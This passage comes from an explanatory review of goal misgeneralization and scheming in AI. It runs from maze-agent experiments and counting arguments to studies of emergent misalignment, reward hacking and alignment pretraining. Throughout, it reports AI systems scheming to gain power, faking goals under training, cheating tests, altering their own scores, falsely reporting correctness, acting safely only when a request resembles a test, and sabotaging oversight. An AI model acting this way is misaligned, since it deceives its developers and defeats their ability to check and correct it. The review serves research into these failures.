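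4. For each stage of training, adjust w in 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal.
5. Use the final w to predict the agent's choices in all 276 tests.

The saliency matrix also allows for confusion between features, because training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another. The matrix, the starting value and one further number, τ, are the same for every agent. The researchers fitted these parameters, 57 numbers in total, to the observed choices.

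In the simulation, τ rewards some randomness and so limits how valuable a goal can become. When the goal is the only object in the maze, each step changes w by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) × Sᵀφ

The second factor contains the goal's features, weighted by how easily the network learns them. The first factor shrinks to zero as the goal's total value v approaches 1/τ, so training stops changing anything, regardless of which features produced that value.

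A simplified calculation shows how this produces the effects in the mazes. In the fitted model, the feature strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Suppose that features are never confused, all values start at zero, and each stage continues until the goal's total value is 1. The goal's features then share the missing value in proportion to their strengths. For a red cross, red receives 4.5/(4.5 + 8.9), or 0.34, and the cross shape receives the other 0.66.

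| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Red is already worth 0.56 after training on the red diamond, so only 0.44 is left to assign in the second stage, and crosses get 0.29 of it. Diamonds keep their value because a red cross contains no diamond. In the third row, a red diamond is worth 1.15 in total and a red cross 1.00, so this simplified agent would prefer its old goal to the one it learned last.

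Psychologists know this pattern from animal learning. In the theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the strength of every cue present changes in proportion to λ − ΣV, where ΣV is the combined strength of those cues and λ is the most that the outcome can support. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, which is called blocking. If the light and the tone appear together from the start, the more noticeable one gains most of the strength, which is called overshadowing. This theory partly inspired Brown and Young, and the factor 1 − τv plays the same role as λ − ΣV.

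The same mathematics may explain why distractors help. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond. A preference for red makes both equally attractive, so the agent needs a preference for crosses to reach the cross instead of the diamond. If the agent does not confuse features, red gains value only in proportion to how often the agent reaches neither object, which becomes rare as the agent improves.

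### How well the predictions worked

Brown and Young compared their method with versions that ignored part of the training history. The error in the table is the KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, which is zero for perfect predictions. For the middle column, they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, then predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Method | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly, all agents |
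|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The method recovered most of what it could, since fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting them from training, would still have given an error of 0.125. It did less well at predicting which of the two objects an agent preferred. When the researchers excluded the outcome of reaching neither object, it was right 79.0% of the time.

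An agent's earlier goals clearly matter, since the version of the method that used only the last training stage did much worse. The order of the goals mattered far less overall. It could hardly have made a large difference on average, because many agents had only one goal and half of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis had goals with no feature in common. Order mattered more when the method had to predict two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

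These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and no agent had more than two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that testing many similar combinations of goals serves a similar purpose to repeating runs, but this approach could miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A method that predicts typical preferences would probably miss such an agent.

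The bigger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that it depends on knowing all the relevant features in advance. The researchers knew them because they had designed the objects, and they could train hundreds of small agents to measure how strongly each feature affected the result. Developers of a large AI system have no such list of possible goals and can't afford to train the system hundreds of times.

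### Are unintended goals more likely?

Even without such measurements, one can ask which kinds of goal are simplest or most common. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a trained network that itself searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. They give several reasons to expect this objective to differ from the one the developers used to train the network.

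Many objectives may lead to equally good behaviour in training, but only one of them is the intended one. Some of the others will probably be simpler, and training may favour them because of that. Proxy goals can also save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Finally, a system can benefit from pursuing a proxy before it has learned how the proxy relates to the intended goal, so it may learn proxies first.

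Better training data can rule out some wrong objectives. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, an agent that values pressing the button behaves exactly like one that values light. But the reward arrives only after the delay, so the data contain evidence that the reward depends on the lamp. Training may or may not use that evidence. Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative.

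In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines the worry that training could produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A system that wants to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over the long run could have the same reason to scheme, because good performance might protect its goal from further training. A system that performs well without scheming needs a goal much closer to what the training rewards. Among the systems that do well, there are therefore, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers, which might suggest that training will probably produce a schemer.

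*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is mostly about whether we have such a reason.

Carlsmith himself doesn't accept the simple version, because it assumes that training picks at random among all the systems that perform well, when training may favour one type over another. Knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells you little about where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Even enormous ratios may not matter. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, a hundred steps would be enough to overcome the ratio, and large training runs have far more than that.

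He gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument, which holds that because many different goals could lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level and understands its own situation.

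### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. The functions that fit those examples but fail on the other problems vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the examples would therefore almost certainly fail, yet networks trained on this problem generalise.

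Networks can also represent the failing functions. Other researchers succeeded in training networks to do well on their training data and badly on new cases. The parameters of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In the example that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases, while the nearby networks trained to fail did little better than guessing.

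Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count a die's six faces equally, each gets a one-in-six chance, but if we count every orientation equally, we would expect the die to come to rest on a corner quite often. They reject Carlsmith's hazy counting argument for the same reason and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which grew out of a draft of their essay, adds a concern that some policy proposals rest on arguments of this kind.

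They are right that an unweighted count predicts very little, but their comparison with overfitting is less convincing for goals. A network that only memorises its examples fails on new cases from the same distribution, so ordinary testing exposes it. The CoinRun agent would have passed such a test, so passing one doesn't show that an agent has learned the intended goal.

In comments on the essay, defenders of counting arguments said they had never meant to count every function equally. They argued that a proper count gives simple functions more weight, because more parameter settings produce them. This weighting answers the comparison with overfitting, but the result now depends mostly on how much extra weight simple functions get, and even a slightly weaker simplicity bias can change it a great deal.

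### How much simpler is the wrong goal?

Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simpler a system could be if it had a scheming goal. An advanced system has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so goals differ only in the information needed to specify which concept to pursue. If a system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal instead of an average one saves at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do probably outweighs this saving.

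But 50 bits is small only compared with the size of the model. If each additional bit halved the probability that training would find a goal, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about a million billion times more likely. How much the difference matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours simplicity when it shapes goals, which Carlsmith's estimate leaves open.

He also notes that if simplicity alone determined what goal a system learned, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He finds this implausible and expects goals to have more to do with what was important in training.

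Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can misbehave without being caught. One reply is that this is only evidence that deception is hard for networks to learn. If we assume a system capable enough to plan and deceive, training has already overcome that difficulty.

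They also doubt that an AI system has a separate "goal" that training sets. Their example is a program that generates many plans for a hospital operation with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Even with a huge number of plans, they expect the program to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a clever plot to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from an internal score alone. However, Mini and colleagues could redirect a maze-solving agent by changing a small part of its network, so a target can be at least partly separate from the skill of reaching it.

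### What the mazes can settle

The maze experiments support the claim that more than one goal often fits an agent's training. They are also evidence that the choice among those goals is not random, since a simple model with ten latent values predicted most of the agents' preferences. This supports Belrose and Pope's argument that we need to know the actual inductive bias.

But the experiments also count against Belrose and Pope's view that an AI system's goals are easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data. An agent trained to reach a red cross and another trained to reach a red diamond both behaved as their rewards required, but one later followed mainly shape and the other mainly colour. Predicting this difference required both the training data and measurements of how easily the network learned each feature.

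The persistence of early goals is a problem for any argument that considers only which final system is simplest or performs best. Two agents trained on the same two goals could end up with different preferences if they learned the goals in a different order. The maze results also fit Carlsmith's expectation that goals will be related to training, but they are weak evidence for it because the agents had little to pursue besides the colours and shapes of objects.

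Commenters on the essay disagreed about what CoinRun shows. One pointed out that placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of levels largely fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, so the fix shouldn't have worked if unintended goals were overwhelmingly likely. Another replied that the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme. A sufficiently capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training, whatever its real goal, so moving the coin would not expose it.

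The same limit applies to Brown and Young's agents. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system has a reason to fake its goal only if it cares about what happens after its parameters change, understands what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Nothing suggests that Brown and Young's networks, which steer a grey circle through an 8 × 8 maze, meet any of these conditions.

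## Do language models learn wrong goals in the same way?

The agents in the maze experiments began with random parameters, so their preferences came only from their mazes and from the way their networks learn. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text before they start to reward it, so it already has learned biases about what questions mean and how people and AI systems behave. These biases don't reliably prevent it from learning wrong goals. In one recent experiment, language models learned an unintended rule, much as the CoinRun agent did, even though every rewarded answer was correct. Several better-known cases involve a different failure, in which models misbehaved broadly after training that demonstrated or rewarded bad behaviour.

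### When the correct answer is always A

The coin in CoinRun always lay at the right end of the level. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built the same flaw into a maths test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned 1,266 school word problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer in position A. A model could therefore earn rewards by solving the problems or by choosing A. Control models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

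The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In three stages, the models learned first to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by their reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. Training rewarded the right format and the right letter, but not good reasoning.

On 135 new problems with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. The version trained on problems where the answer was always A chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what a model would score if it ignored the question. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly went on solving the problems, but size alone can't explain this, since the Llama model was larger than several models in the study and its accuracy still dropped sharply.

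The models often reasoned correctly even when their final answer was wrong, which suggests that training had not destroyed their ability to do maths. In one problem about the prices of juice boxes, a model correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows how often a model's reasoning reached the right result but its final choice was wrong, using two measures. One extracts the last number from the reasoning, and the other relies on another language model's judgement.

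| Model | Number check, options shuffled in training | Number check, always A in training | Model judge, options shuffled in training | Model judge, always A in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

The two measures give different rates for the problem, but both rise sharply in the same models. Those models kept a skill and followed an unintended rule even though their training reward was correct, so this is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. The word "goal" overstates what they learned, though, since the behavior is only choosing a letter. The smallest models showed little sign of preserved skill, and their failures look more like an ordinary loss of competence.

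Always choosing A earns the same reward as solving the problems only if the model solves every one, though Mishra and colleagues describe the rewards as identical. A model that solves 67% of the problems gets the reward for correctness 67% of the time, while one that always picks A gets it every time. Training therefore favoured the shortcut, but less strongly for models that could already solve nearly every problem. This may partly explain why the largest Qwen models resisted it.

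The order of the stages may also have mattered. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model already chose A on every attempt by the end of the letter-only stage, all its attempts at any later question would earn the same reward for correctness, so training would not push it to base its answer on its reasoning. In the mazes, an early preference for red similarly kept some agents from learning to value crosses. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

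The rule also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control version. The researchers then asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly. When killing was option A, the same model chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% for the control. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing, so it was following the position rather than a preference for killing. This test used only one question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

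Another 200 training steps with shuffled options fixed some models but not others. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

### Bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a model's broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) on a narrow kind of bad output. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, reported it in 2025 and published a version of the report in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes and no warning about them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

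Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Mild misalignment appeared even when only part of the data was bad (25% of the health advice or 75% of the code).

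Rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave them only 4.5% of the time. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

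The choice of questions and judge therefore affects the result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 data sets, and also found that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in very different ways.

In all these experiments, the training signal itself was wrong because it taught the model to give harmful answers, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But the training data did not settle how broadly the model should generalize. "Write insecure code" and "harm people whenever possible" both fit 6,000 examples of insecure code, so an inductive bias is needed to explain why a model learns something closer to the broader rule.

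### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that broad misalignment is the easier solution. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model's parameters is enough to fit the data, and stable if it survives small disturbances to those parameters.

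Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also searched for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. If a narrow solution were easy to find, some run should have fitted the financial advice at least as well as another while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the small gaps shrank as they used more test questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its bad training data, the more misaligned it became.

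This is consistent with the proposal but is a weak test of it. The search used one model and one data set, and all the runs may have reached similar solutions. A narrow solution might exist that changing the step size would never reach.

One possible explanation for the result treats learning as compression. "Give harmful answers" may take fewer bits to describe than "give harmful answers about medicine and good answers about everything else". If the training data contain only bad medical advice, both rules predict the data equally well, so adding more bad medical advice will never favour the longer rule. Adding good answers on other subjects should favour it, because the shorter rule predicts those answers badly.

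Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, so the harmful behavior had spread beyond recipes without becoming general.

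The same pattern appeared in models trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o was misaligned less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python code. GPT-4.1, a later model, was misaligned 31.2% of the time when given that instruction. The good examples taught the models to behave well on ordinary requests, but the models still had to infer which requests counted as ordinary.

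### Characters learned in pretraining

Another explanation is that a model treats its training examples as clues about a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model must imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems to predict text. In their account, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. When a model is trained to insert security holes that nobody asked for, the examples favour characters who would do that, and those characters tend to be malicious in other ways too.

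In its strictest form, this is Bayesian inference with a prior from pretraining. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious character would write a given piece of insecure code 50 times as often as a careful one. After one such example, the odds fall to about 2 to 1 in favour of the careful character. After a second, they are about 25 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. If the user had requested insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they expect training to reuse existing characters because that is a simple way to fit the data.

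The best evidence comes from studying the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity down into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. One was normally active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features were related to sarcasm. In follow-up work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features had become weaker during fine-tuning and that reactivating them could realign the models. So misalignment may involve losing the helpful character as well as gaining a harmful one.

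Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers without showing it any examples. A reward, which is a single number, contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. This is easier to explain if the model could already produce the harmful character and training only had to select it.

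Li and colleagues reject this account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on 822 test prompts was to its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and used the layer of each network that gave the best result, so the correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts.

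Li and colleagues found that presenting the same training content as code instead of conversation reduced misalignment by about half on average. They also tested whether one internal direction, a particular pattern of activity, controls misalignment in every model. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the direction found in that same model reduced misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

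To compare fine-tuning with playing a character, the researchers instructed models to be evil and found almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). They conclude that fine-tuned models have not taken on a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was about −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. For Gemma, it was strongly positive under the evil instruction.

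The results are evidence against a complete change of character that shows up in every context. They are weaker evidence against a character that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their models. Familiar characters could explain what the misbehaviour looks like, and a context's similarity to the training data could explain whether it appears there.

Neither explanation will help much if part of the effect comes from incidental features of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, which has little to do with a character's morals. Once the lengths matched, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour over repeated rounds of training.

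### Does cheating in training spread?

Developers don't usually train models on insecure code deliberately, but they can reward bad behaviour by mistake. Models may then learn reward hacking (also called specification gaming), such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to hack rewards in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products could become misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues note that after further training on human feedback, one of these models was still misaligned, but only in certain contexts.

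The OpenAI researchers saw a more limited spread. Their models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and then deceived people, made things up and sabotaged oversight more often. They gave no misaligned answers on the main test for emergent misalignment, although the toxic persona feature was more active in one of these models. In both studies the reward was wrong because it favored cheating, so the cheating itself was not goal misgeneralization, but how widely the dishonesty spread still depended on the models' inductive biases.

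A language model may learn a wrong goal even when its final answers are rewarded correctly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports that a model became more inclined to hack rewards after training on outcomes with perfect labels. The model was trained by a form of context distillation, in which a model produces answers under one prompt and then learns to give them under another. The paper reports that half of the samples mentioned a test case in their written reasoning and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The labels were correct for the outcomes, but training also reinforced the reasoning behind them. Whether this is strict goal misgeneralization depends on whether "the training signal" means only the labels or everything the model learned to imitate.

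A study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also blurs the line. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four games in which the researchers left a loophole for models to find during reinforcement learning.

| Task | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Respond to harmful and harmless requests written in different styles | To behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely otherwise |
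| Answer questions and report whether the answers are correct, with few audits | To report that they were correct in any case |
| Summarise texts for a score based on overlapping words | To increase the overlap and write less useful summaries |
| Submit a program in a file that also contains a score | To change the score |

The exploits became more common as models became more capable. Learning one exploit could help a model discover others, and models trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more.

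IBM Research distinguishes these failures from standard reward hacking because a flaw in the environment can mislead a model even if the reward is well designed. That is true of the maths questions where the correct answer is always option A, but most of these games have a faulty reward, which a model can earn with a false report, a bad summary or an altered score. Even in the game with different writing styles, the models reportedly found the exploit by chance and were then rewarded for it. This would be strict goal misgeneralization only if unsafe answers had never been rewarded in training and the models had relied on style because it happened to predict which answers were rewarded.

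*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also blurs this distinction. It lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, although the two need different remedies.

### When human text helps

So far, models' learned biases have mostly made matters worse, but they can also favour the intended goal. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and the models mostly work on tasks that people set. An instruction such as "tidy up this file" fits countless absurd behaviours, but a model trained on text in which people use such phrases should favour the sensible one. *A case for model persona research* observes that models have so far generalised decently by default, although it attributes this partly to luck.

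Some of the experiments on bad behaviour support this. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on much the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for educational purposes, and found no broad misalignment in their tests. What the models learned therefore depended on the request as well as the answer, much as a person would judge a teacher's example differently from sabotage. The educational requests did not give complete protection, as Dubiński and colleagues later found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when new prompts resembled those in the training data.

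Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to another. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5% of its answers on the main test were misaligned. The finding about answer lengths is a reason for caution in interpreting the speed of such recoveries.

The large Qwen models' results in the maths experiment are also encouraging. The CoinRun agent had seen coins only in its training levels, whereas these models had presumably read many multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer could be any letter. That may have helped them avoid the shortcut, though their skill at maths could also explain it.

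Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the pretraining content about AI. They described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

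| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, topics not covered by the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added text made up only about 1% of the total, but its effect survived later training for helpfulness and safety. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. These results show that pretraining can provide a bias towards good goals, but not how the models would act with real power, because choosing between two descriptions is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

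Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the main questions, so what people write about AI seems to have made the models more likely to make such choices. For example, when Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. This is a standard goal in stories about dangerous AI, and the model's later training is very unlikely to have encouraged it.

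*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that examples of actual chatbots in pretraining text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while discussions of future superintelligent systems focus on misalignment. According to the paper, the evidence about current systems will probably matter more as long as development is gradual. A model much more capable than its predecessors might resemble the AI in those discussions more than it resembles the chatbots.

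Human text also offers little guidance for some situations that only AI systems face. Few characters in books are comfortable with being switched off or modified, and few have to coordinate with many copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such characters to the training data, because a model that draws on human examples could otherwise respond to a shutdown as most people would to a threat to their lives.

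## How can a mismatch be found or reduced before deployment?

Besides changing a model's pretraining text, which affects the goals it favours before anyone rewards it, developers can change the situations in which they train it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but the researchers already knew which levels would separate the coin from the end of the level. Developers of a new system usually don't know which proxy goal it might learn, so they need a method that finds situations where the proxy and the intended goal differ. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that one training objective would prevent goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions, and tested methods based on it in small mazes.

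### Levels that separate two goals

The proofs treat the world as a collection of levels, each a fully specified situation. In the main example, a level is a maze with walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese in fixed places. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Levels with the cheese in the top-left corner are non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Training in these levels can't teach the mouse that going to the corner is wrong.

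A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than a fixed amount, C, under the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is not in the corner, a mouse can go straight to the corner and stay there until time runs out. This is optimal for the proxy goal, but the mouse never gets the cheese. The definition uses "some policy" because other policies that are optimal for the proxy goal may do better under the intended one. The proxy goal counts only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that goes there first and then fetches the cheese is also optimal for the proxy.

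Suppose the share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

### What ordinary training permits

Reinforcement learning normally tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the best possible average, by an amount of at most ε. Let V(π) be the average return of policy π by the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V* be the highest average that any policy could achieve on the same levels. According to the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment and has

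V(π) ≥ V* − ε in training

V(π) < V* − βC after deployment

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the optimum. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal is optimal in the other 99% of levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01, and training may stop there. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average return is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the optimum.

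The condition α ≤ ε is stricter than necessary if each mistake produces a loss of less than 1. If pursuing the proxy goal produces a loss of 0.5 in each distinguishing training level, the average loss stays within 0.02 as long as such levels make up no more than 4% of training.

The theorem shows that training can end with a proxy-seeking policy, but not how likely this is, which depends on the agent's inductive biases.

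### Minimising the largest regret

A rare failure barely lowers an average, but it can determine the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose minimising the largest regret that a policy has in any level. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the policy's expected return in that level and the maximum is over all policies π′. The second theorem applies to any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible value. Such a policy always has

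V(π) ≥ V* − ε after deployment

whatever mix of levels it meets there.

The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy could then, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. In the example, the proxy-seeking policy has a regret of more than 0.5 in distinguishing levels, far above a tolerance of 0.02. Any policy within that tolerance stays within 0.02 of the optimum even when 90% of levels are distinguishing. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the optimum for every possible mix of levels has a largest regret of at most ε.

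Minimising the worst regret would be more useful than maximising the worst return. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy gets a return of zero. Good and bad policies would therefore have the same worst return, but every policy has zero regret in these mazes because none could have done better.

### Training with an adversary

A complex environment has too many levels to check them all. Training therefore uses an adversary, a program that searches for levels in which the current policy has high regret. The simpler of the two adversaries in the study works as follows:

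1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimate the policy's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. Train the policy on levels from the store and update their estimates.
4. Keep alternating between new levels and stored ones.

If the mouse ignores the cheese, it has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. These levels fill the store, and the mouse practises on them until it learns to get the cheese. Its regret on these levels then falls, and other levels replace them.

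The more advanced adversary, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it uses for training. Once it finds a level that exposes the wrong goal, it can produce many similar ones by editing that level, rather than relying on chance to find them.

Both adversaries use the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers tried two ways of finding it. The first took the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, which works in any environment but can be too low. The second solved the maze exactly with a separate algorithm, which gives the right answer but is rarely possible outside simple games.

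### Results in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed for agents to reliably pursue the intended goal.

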